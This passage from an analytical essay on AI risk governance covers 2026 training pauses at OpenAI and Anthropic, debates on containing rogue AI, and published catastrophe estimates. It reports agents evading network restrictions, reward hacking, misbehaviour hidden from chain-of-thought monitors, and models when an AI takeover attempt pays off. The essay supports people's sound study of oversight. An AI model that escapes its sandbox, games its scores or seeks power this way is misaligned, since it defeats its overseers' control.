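Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had said on 14 August that the safeguards in its risk report meant it did not need to halt its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause. No similar pause at Google, Meta or a Chinese developer seems to have become public.

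So leaders will sometimes slow down without a promise from their rivals, which would not happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma. But the companies gave up little. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and two weeks is a small fraction of the year or two Amodei wants. Each company was also responding to its own embarrassing failures, so neither pause is evidence that a leader would stop because of something a competitor's system had done. Anthropic also took weeks to disclose its pause, so a rival deciding in mid-August whether to slow down could not have relied on knowing about it.

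OpenAI soon had to stop again, after an agent in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, reported by the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later. The company halted training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models and decided to abandon the training run involved. ChatGPT and its other public services continued as usual. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company later announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

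The fast September response shows that the new monitoring worked, but also that the August repairs had not closed every gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the first pauses that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

In all of these cases, the leaders' own systems failed. This is a serious problem for the view that correcting the leaders is enough, since the most capable systems are likely to be the first that can do great harm. Advocates can reply that leaders also have the money and staff to notice failures, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in outside investigators. However, the failures may be correlated. Both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments, so two careful leaders may offer less protection than two independent ones would. A good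 fix could spread between them for the same reason.

The incidents were also relatively easy to notice. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that examined OpenAI's agents, described their behaviour as an attempt to get better scores, not part of a longer-term scheme. A system that was hiding its aims might go undetected. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and research cited by Fortune (2026) shows that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. The pauses are therefore fairly good evidence that leaders will correct misbehaviour they can see, but little evidence of how they would handle hidden misbehaviour.

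### Does seeking a lead make everyone less careful?

Anthropic argues that a close race between American and Chinese companies would push both to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate, so a comfortable lead should make caution easier. The difficulty is gaining that lead without speeding up the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to set a good example, it induces others to race as well. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being the leading company makes it easier to pull others upward but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also concedes a company can still set an example from second place, which weakens the safety case for being first.

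The same problem arises between countries. If a three-year lead in AI really is like Marines against swordsmen, China has a strong reason to keep the United States from getting one, by racing harder, stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large lead. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the two superpowers agreed their first major limits on missiles in 1972, when they were much closer to equal. Still, a lead does not have to come from racing. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

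### Concentrated power

A leader strong enough to protect everyone from unsafe AI could also dominate them. Howard (2023) made an early version of this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in response to proposals for licensing the most advanced models. He argues that developers cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so licensing would in practice leave the public with restricted services while a few companies kept the full models. If AI became extremely powerful, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and others would try to steal the models or take over the companies and agencies that controlled them. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and let many people use open models to study AI and defend against it.

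Critics made similar complaints about Amodei's September essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it made the case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

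Amodei shares much of the underlying worry, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. Embedded evaluators and a law that can block unsafe models would be such checks. They suit a group of leaders under democratic governments much better than a single leader with a decisive advantage, because nobody could enforce a check against an actor that can overpower everyone else. Keeping several leaders avoids that danger but requires each of them to be safe.

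Howard's alternative, openness, gives up one of the main means of correction, because developers cannot recall open models. He also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The July incident happened during a company's internal testing, before any customer was involved. Howard could reasonably count a test as a use, but a law that covered only products on the market would not have applied to the incident.

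## The case that defences and rival AI systems can contain an uncorrected developer

If the careless fifth company's system goes wrong, the other four companies will still have systems of about the same ability, governments will have armies, and engineers will be able to repair the software it attacks. Some people think this opposition would usually be enough to contain the system. On this view, the world needs neither a treaty covering every developer nor one dominant leader, because it can tolerate some uncorrected AI systems much as it tolerates some criminals.

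Leopold Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith argued about this in detail in 2021, when the foundation Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness* three years later, was one of the reviewers, and Carlsmith answered him point by point.

### Many rivals against one rogue system

Aschenbrenner (2021) argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that society already contains powerful agents with bad goals and that competition keeps them in check. His examples were Amazon and China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He expected competition to restrain a misaligned AI too, as long as many other capable AIs already existed when it appeared. He agreed that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build a misaligned AI in the world of 2021.

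Aschenbrenner thought that defenders would have specialised AIs for stopping hackers and more general ones they could order to fight a rogue system. They could also cut off its computing power by having the US Navy intercept chip shipments or by destroying data centres with missiles. He doubted that an AI could get round these defences by deceiving everyone for years, because the same or very similar systems would have to run both the American and the Chinese armed forces, and each country has a strong reason to make sure its own military AI really does defend against the other's. He could imagine a frightening failure that people managed to contain, followed by a moratorium during which narrower AI systems helped to solve alignment.

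He still did not think containment was certain. If misaligned AIs had already done more than $1 trillion of damage, he thought there was about a 20% chance they would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's estimate was 40%.

### Losing to many AIs at once

Carlsmith replied that AIs could hold each other in check without leaving people in power. Humans compete with each other, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans. He imagined a world of very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, where no AI can defeat the others but human institutions can't compete with any of them.

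So Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on people and the tools they control keeping up with misaligned systems. They could build aligned systems that are just as capable. Carlsmith would welcome this, but fears that it may be too hard or that the alignment tax may be too high. Otherwise, people would have to rely on other advantages, such as control of chips, existing armies, and misaligned AIs that still do useful work under supervision. Carlsmith called relying on these advantages "a temporary fix if it works at all", because the most capable systems would keep improving.

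He was especially doubtful about ordering one misaligned AI to fight another. By assumption, the defending AI will also seek power in some situations. Its owners will want it to win, so they will be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. Making sure that it fights only as they intend is almost the same problem as aligning it.

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in a correlated way. Carlsmith thought there was an obvious common cause. If nobody knows how to align such systems, everybody who builds one will build a misaligned one, even if the AIs do not conspire. Carlsmith's argument is stronger, as the partly shared cause of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. If four companies share a flawed method, their AIs are not independent defenders.

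Controlling chips is also only a partial defence. Training uses far more computing than running the finished system, so a trained AI might pose a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips. It could get more by buying them, hacking into them or persuading people to provide them. Officials might not believe the warning, or might consider the consequences of a strike too severe. Carlsmith also did not assume that people would correct every smaller power grab. The world might put up with an AI that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money, as it does with other problems.

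He also did not count on a useful warning. The system behind it would have to be alarming enough to stop a hugely profitable industry worldwide but not capable enough to succeed, and he suspected that few systems would fall between those limits. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a milder warning, followed by a few weeks of pauses at two companies.

### When a takeover attempt is a bad bet

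Opposition might also discourage an AI from trying to take over in the first place. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume an AI so capable that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, it is much less clear that the AI would attempt it. In simplified form, an attempt makes sense for the AI only if

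$$pS + (1-p)F > B$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $S$ is the value it places on a successful takeover (less whatever it dislikes doing along the way), $F$ is the value of a failed attempt, and $B$ is the best it can get without trying. If $S$ is 100, $F$ is 0 and $B$ is 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance. If it has to share the gains with other AIs that have different goals, $S$ might fall to 80, and it would need 75%.

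Defences that would defeat only half of all attempts could therefore deter every attempt by such an AI. They would not deter an AI that is nearly certain to win, or one that gets nothing it values from cooperating, since $B$ is then 0 and almost any gamble looks worthwhile. Carlsmith adds that people have given much less attention to AIs that would need each other's help, which is the case that matters most in a world with several developers.

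### Copying the other side's strategy

The strategy-stealing argument from game theory gives a more formal reason to hope that a well-behaved majority could withstand an uncorrected developer. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

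In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI. He assumed that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could also do with their own AI. If an uncorrected developer's AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. On this assumption, one uncorrected developer causes a loss in proportion to its share of resources, so the rule is close to summation rather than weakest-link.

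The copy has to be as good as the original, however, and here the form of the alignment tax matters. Suppose that aligned systems need a fifth more computing to do the same work. People's advantage of 99 to 1 shrinks to about 82 to 1 and stays there. But suppose instead that alignment slows growth, so that the unaligned AI's resources double every year while everyone else's grow by only half. The ratio between them then falls by a quarter each year, and the 1% catches up in about 16 years:

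$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(2/1.5)} \approx 16$$

A lasting handicap of this kind is what would make Carlsmith's fix temporary.

People may also fail to copy the strategy because they aren't trying to. Christiano worried about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Some strategies also wouldn't help people even if they could copy them. People need clean air, food and functioning hospitals, while an AI needs electricity and working machines, so if the AI releases a pathogen, people gain nothing by releasing another.

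### Time to adapt

Many defences can work without an AI as good as the attacker's, as long as they are ready in time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in April 2025. She calls the time it takes models that anyone can get to catch up with the best models an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

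Like MIRI's treaty drafters, Toner expects that once somebody reaches a given level of AI ability, matching it will get cheaper. Rules aimed at the frontier can focus on a few enormous data centres, but rules meant to keep terrorists from getting AI that can help them attack a power grid would have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

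If defenders need $D$ months to prepare, they will be ready as long as

$$D \le W + L$$

where $W$ is how long before the capability reaches the frontier they can see it coming, and $L$ is the lag before it becomes widely available. Better tests and forecasts increase $W$. Delaying open releases increases $L$, and Toner supports doing so for limited periods, although she rejects trying to prevent the spread forever. She thought that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

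The lag helps only against developers who are behind. If the careless fifth company is a year behind the others, defenders have that year to prepare, but if it is level with them, $L$ is zero and defenders have only their advance warning. Toner's argument therefore best fits the view that the leaders must be corrected and that correcting the others can wait. She also says that her argument doesn't apply to takeover by AI systems themselves, and that the buffers may be too short if progress is very fast.

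*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the measures society could take in that time into those that prevent a harmful use, those that stop it from succeeding, and those that limit the damage afterwards. Two of the paper's examples apply directly to containment.

| Measure | Terrorists use AI to attack infrastructure | Institutions hand important decisions to AI |
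|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers; detect intruders sooner | Restrict automation in high-stakes roles until systems prove trustworthy |
| Defend | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share information about threats | Require human oversight; audit decisions before acting on them |
| Remedy | Keep backup power; rehearse repairs; compensate victims | Remove harmful AI from its role; share reports of failures |

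Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not claim they would be enough. The last row works only if the harm is reversible, and they warn that some kinds of damage may become permanent if nobody stops them early. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Removing a harmful AI from its role also requires somebody to still have the power to remove it, which an AI takeover would put in doubt.

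### Resilience instead of restriction

Toner would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities a little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should reject nonproliferation altogether. They regard it as a single point of failure, because a society that relied on restricting access would have little else to protect it if someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from.

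Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example is phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. An AI asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or theft, so training it to refuse harmful requests will do little to prevent phishing. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They think that stronger infrastructure and better security would also be the main protection against a misaligned AI.

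That last step is the weakest. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because organisations will try a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, and will shut it down if it misbehaves. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and the uncorrected developer may be an army. They concede that some measures that promote resilience, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but that would not recall models already released.

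Their argument is stronger for ordinary hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download these tools, but defenders have gained more from them, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Protecting these services requires many separate institutions to do their jobs well, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government does not have a good record of organising this.

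### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026, the defenders of much of the web had to race attackers in public. The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but its maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a security team called Calif used AI to help build working attacks. Two of the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

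Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and the foundation spent months getting patches to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. This small-scale adaptation buffer was imperfect. Attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the public release, and mass activity began soon after it (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). Website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell if it had worked (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

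Accounts of how well the defence worked differ. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) described a broken embargo and a scramble in which some websites shut down as a precaution. Whittaker wrote a week later that the embargo had largely held and that defenders had mostly averted a wave of mass hacks. Both accounts can be true, because the biggest hosts had their patches before the details leaked. Whittaker also thought "we got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit, and many servers remained unpatched. In November, researchers described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

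The outcome is encouraging for people who think one careless AI developer need not endanger everyone. A website owner who installs the patch is protected from this attack even if other owners don't install it, just as the landowner in Brooks's example is protected by building a dike around all of his own land. The total damage depends on how many servers remain vulnerable, so the rule is closer to summation than to weakest-link.

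But all those owners relied on one small group to write the repair. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that the foundation had one full-time employee. The attackers were also probably people, some of them highly skilled, who had a head start of a few days. A frontier AI attacking many kinds of software at once would leave defenders much less time for each, and no months-long embargo in which to prepare.

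### Engineered pathogens

Unlike a vulnerability in a server, an infection spreads while people are still working on a defence. If 100 people catch a new disease and the number of infections doubles every five days, it reaches 100 million in about 100 days. In 2021, the G7 countries adopted the same 100 days as their target for having a vaccine ready after the discovery of a new pandemic threat. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. Health workers then have to vaccinate people one at a time, whereas a large web host can patch thousands of sites in an afternoon.

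The attacker's task is harder in biology too. AI may supply information, but an attacker still has to get materials and equipment and learn practical skills. Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders to concentrate on those steps. They suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to get past the controls.

DNA screening can sometimes improve almost as quickly as software. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins, and the screening tools DNA suppliers use often missed the new versions. The researchers worked with the toolmakers on a patch, after which the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. However, an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and many countries don't require screening, so DNA supply is a weakest-link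 problem even if AI development is not.

Defences that work against any pathogen would help more. Toner suggests universal flu vaccines, antivirals that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. Most of these take years to develop or build up, so they have to be ready before an attack. Aschenbrenner took the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence that society is cautious about new technology and would shut down a dangerous AI, but the same caution delays defences in a pandemic. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines, although he thought doing so could have made them available at least six months sooner.

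Until such defences are in place, the risk that AI will help someone make a pathogen depends mostly on the least careful developer, even if that developer is well behind the frontier.

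## How published risk estimates treat the number of developers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith's disagreement about containment came down to the fifth, which is the chance that misaligned AIs would permanently disempower humanity after already doing more than $1 trillion of damage. Estimates of this kind assign a probability to each step, but they rarely include a step for the number of developers. That number usually enters through the wording of the premises or the scenario the reader imagines.

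### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems ("advanced, planning, strategically aware"). He estimates each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true.

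The table compares his numbers with two later sets. The forecaster Eli Lifland published one in a 2022 review. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the other, which comes from superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
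| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, together doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 80% | 5% |
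| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact result. His low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his central estimate had risen above 10%. Anyone who now considers the first two premises settled gets about 10% from his estimates for the other four.

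### "Some" systems, "in aggregate"

Premise 4 requires only that "some" deployed systems seek power, so one careless developer could make it true even if all the others were careful. But the trillion-dollar damage threshold, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is a combined total, so a hundred systems that each did $10 billion of damage would also reach it.

Premise 5 is just as flexible, because the scaling only has to happen "in aggregate". One escaped system could disempower everyone, or many unconnected systems could do it together. The premises therefore cover both a weakest-link world and one in which harms add up, but don't indicate which is more likely. Two people could both estimate 40% even if one thinks a single failure would be enough and the other thinks it would take failures across half the industry.

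Premise 3 depends partly on who is building the systems, even though it looks like a claim about technology. A cautious company might reject a system that a company losing the race would find attractive. Carlsmith lists differences in caution among the reasons people might deploy systems they know could be misaligned.

Like MIRI's treaty drafters, Carlsmith expects the ability to build dangerous systems to spread unless people work to prevent it. He argues that the number of developers would hardly matter if alignment were so easy that everyone achieved it by default. Otherwise, more developers mean more risk that one of them is overconfident, cares little about harm to others, or works where the law is weak. Developers that spend less on alignment may also improve their systems faster, which would give the least careful developers the most powerful AI. On the other hand, he notes that responsible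 developers may have more money and talent, and that competing to be first has not obviously made drug companies abandon safety.

This discussion clearly influenced his 65% for premise 4, which he justifies partly by the large number of actors and the poor prospects for international coordination. His short explanation of the 40% for premise 5 mentions neither.

Carlsmith compares AI to climate change, where decades of warnings have not been enough, partly because so many actors are involved. One of his anonymous reviewers thought he overstated the problem, because far more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. That objection is good for the first few years but weakens if the cost of building the systems falls.

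The word "some" also matters for a more recent criticism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the very strong claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity if they succeeded. Power is useful for many goals, but most people who want money would not rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad also points out that the standard examples of AIs learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that collected keys when it should have been opening chests.

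This is a reasonable argument that any particular AI is unlikely to attempt a takeover. But premise 4 requires only that some systems seek power, not a wide range. If developers deploy thousands of different systems and one failure is enough, even a rare kind of misalignment could be disastrous. Thorstad's point is more reassuring if there are only a few systems, or if most systems are well-behaved and can contain those that aren't.

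### One incident, or every incident until 2070?

Taken literally, Carlsmith's 40% covers every incident, because premise 5 is true if any misaligned power-seeking before 2070, by any developer's systems, ends in permanent disempowerment. Society therefore has to prevent that outcome every time. In his section on correction, Carlsmith says that people must fix the problem and prevent it from "re-arising". He thinks this will probably require making alignment easier, weakening the incentives to take risks, or reducing the number of actors who can take them, and shutting down one dangerous system does none of these.

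A reader might mistakenly answer a narrower question, which is whether the world would get one trillion-dollar disaster under control. If the chance of failing were 40% in each of five independent disasters, the chance of failing at least once would be about 92%. Carlsmith's overall estimate would then rise from 5% to about 12%. It could not rise much further, because he gives only about a 14% chance that his first four premises are all true.

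However, real disasters would not be independent. Carlsmith expects a frightening failure to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which would make the next failure less likely. He also describes a world where failures keep getting worse because nobody has found an affordable way to align the systems. In that world, containing the first disaster would be little evidence that people could contain the fifth, which would involve more capable AI.

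Carlsmith's estimate only covers the years up to 2070, so it leaves out some of the difficulty. If people contained one failure after another until then, each harder to contain than the last, that would count as a success, although he says a later date would raise his estimate. It would also count as a success if people reached an uneasy truce with an AI, agreeing to share power because it had copied itself so widely that they could not remove it without shutting down the internet. Premise 5 would still be false in that case, but Carlsmith considers the situation dire and doubts it would last.

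### Lifland: imagining a world where no one deploys a dangerous system

Lifland's main complaint was that dividing up the risk this way makes it very hard to account for the number of actors. Readers tend to ask how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. Lifland wanted them to ask instead how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor will deploy a system that does so.

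He compared this to strategy board games, where players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. The final win condition for AI would be a world where aligned systems had reduced the chance of anyone creating a dangerous misaligned one to almost zero. An intermediate one might be a world where the major developers had agreed to slow down, less dangerous AIs helped police everyone else, and researchers used the time to work on alignment. If such states are hard to reach, the chance of catastrophe could be very high. But people hesitate to assign a premise a 90% or 95% probability because it feels overconfident.

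Lifland's numbers multiply to about 30%, nearly six times Carlsmith's result. His higher numbers for premises 4 and 5, where the number of developers matters most, account for a factor of about 2.8. His greater pessimism about alignment accounts for a further factor of 1.9, and the rest comes from incentives. If Carlsmith kept his first three numbers and became certain of premises 4 and 5, he would still get only about 20%. Taking full account of the number of developers could therefore raise Carlsmith's estimate a lot, but not to Lifland's level.

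Carlsmith partly agreed. He thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because it would have to include misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that it was important to reach a state where no actor would deploy a system that disempowers humanity, and that he could have said more clearly that such a state was necessary. Lifland replied that people could study which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without also working out which are best.

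Their agreement doesn't settle the main dispute, which is over how many developers must change their behaviour. In the world Lifland describes as safe, a careless developer could still deploy a misaligned system, as long as others reliably stopped it from disempowering anyone. MIRI's treaty drafters and people who trust in defences could therefore both accept his goal and disagree completely about how many developers must change.

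### Soares: survival needs several things to go right

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), four years before he and Yudkowsky published their book. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises in a version of Carlsmith's argument. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was probably too low.

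Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the number of steps. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will give each a probability of about a half, so the overall probability will be close to $1/2^n$, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

Soares's remedy is to break survival into steps as well. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, numbers he invented as an illustration, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that people might survive without all three, for instance if a less competent research community faced an easy problem.

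Soares's account of how the danger arises depends heavily on there being more than one developer. He thinks humanity would fail if alignment took longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one, even if alignment were not extraordinarily hard. In one of his scenarios, a team knows its system is unsafe but deploys it anyway, because a state has a copy of the code, is already using it recklessly, and seems likely to do something more dangerous next week. Carlsmith found this easy to imagine.

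Soares sees a pivotal act by one team as the way out. His view therefore combines the weakest-link and best-shot rules, since a single developer can kill everyone through carelessness or save everyone by succeeding. Each extra developer adds some chance of both outcomes, but Soares thinks destruction is much easier than rescue, because an AI that doesn't care about people has many more ways to act than one that does.

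He also doubted that a warning would lead to correction. His example was gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He was sure governments would not end it worldwide after Covid-19. Carlsmith found the example fairly convincing but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

These examples differ greatly in how many actors must take part in a correction. Reactor risk is close to a summation problem, because each country that closes its reactors reduces the total. Gain-of-function research is a weakest-link problem, so a ban that leaves out a few laboratories may achieve little. Carlsmith's example is good evidence that frightened societies can act, but not that they can get every actor to stop.

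In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He wrote that most possible outcomes end in ruin and that humanity must follow a narrow course to avoid it. On this reasoning, each added requirement for survival raises the estimated risk, whereas each added premise in Carlsmith's argument lowers it.

### The superforecasters' answers

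The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and far less worried about the second. Their medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice his figure. But they saw only a 5% chance that misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity if it had already done $1 trillion of damage. They apparently expected correction to work in the other 95% of cases, however many developers they had in mind.

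When the superforecasters estimated the total risk directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. Part of the gap may arise because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who also reviewed the report, wrote in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his own numbers multiplied to 0.4%, although he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Both cases suggest that multiplying many premises pushes estimates down, as Soares claimed. But a factor of five is small compared with the gap between the superforecasters' 1% and Soares's 77%.

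The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that AI out of human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, supposing that somebody builds artificial general intelligence by 2070. This isn't directly comparable with their 1% estimate for an earlier deadline, which doesn't assume that anyone builds such AI. Still, a longer period gives more developers time to fail, and defences that work in 2070 may not work a century later.

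Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written reviews had not persuaded him much, and he considered premise 6 largely an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special authority. Replacing the forecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about whether people can prevent and correct failures.

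### Models of one AI and models of many

*A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis*, an earlier paper by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2017), uses a fault tree, an engineering diagram of how smaller failures combine into a disaster. Some branches require several failures together, and others require only one. The tree follows one AI that improves itself, gains a decisive strategic advantage and then acts unsafely. Safe goals or effective confinement could prevent the disaster. Covering five developers would require five such trees, joined so that a catastrophe in any of them counts, and an assumption about how far the developers share the same weaknesses.

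The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published a summary report in 2022, allowed for more than one AI. Its researchers drew a network of linked questions instead of a single chain. In one route to catastrophe, a misaligned AI or a coalition of AIs gains a decisive advantage. In another, people gradually lose influence to many systems, none of which dominates the world. The network also covers whether society can correct its course as problems appear. It is therefore better suited than Carlsmith's list to separating cases where one failure is enough for catastrophe from cases that require many, but it mainly lays out the debate and does not settle the probabilities.

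In the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, the pseudonymous writer Froolow kept Carlsmith's premises but replaced each single number with the range of answers that different people had given. Froolow repeatedly drew an answer at random for each premise and multiplied them together, which produced mostly low-risk worlds and a few very dangerous ones. The headline estimate was about 1.6%. But the main calculation drew each premise separately, even though a world with many careless developers should have a higher chance of both serious failures and failed correction. Separate draws often match a pessimistic answer on one with an optimistic answer on the other, which makes very dangerous worlds look rarer.

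Newer work has not converged on one approach. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies sudden loss of control as a "single-agent" risk. In its example, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones and kills everyone, and the main remedy is to halt development before a model reaches dangerous levels of automated AI research. Halting one developer is enough if no other is close to building such a model, but if five are close, all five have to stop. The paper's diagram does not include a step where a second developer carries on.

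Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closer to addressing the number of developers. They trace several paths to catastrophe, including competition between developers, and treat the first failure, its spread, the failure to intervene and the failure to recover separately. They warn that failures may be correlated if important institutions rely on the same models. They also describe a "capability-control gap", which is what AI can do minus society's combined ability to control it. Combined control could seem adequate even if one developer had almost no control over its system, but they use the gap only as shorthand and don't try to measure it. They give no probability of extinction and reject any single formula that multiplies the same factors for every kind of catastrophe.

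*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is unusual in specifying the scale of the response. It allows for two ways to avoid ruin, breakthroughs in alignment and in global coordination, and does not list national regulation as another.

| Model | Unit of analysis | Number of actors | Are failures independent? | What counts as correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | All misaligned power-seeking until 2070 | Many, number not stated | No, alignment may be hard for everyone | Anything that prevents permanent disempowerment |
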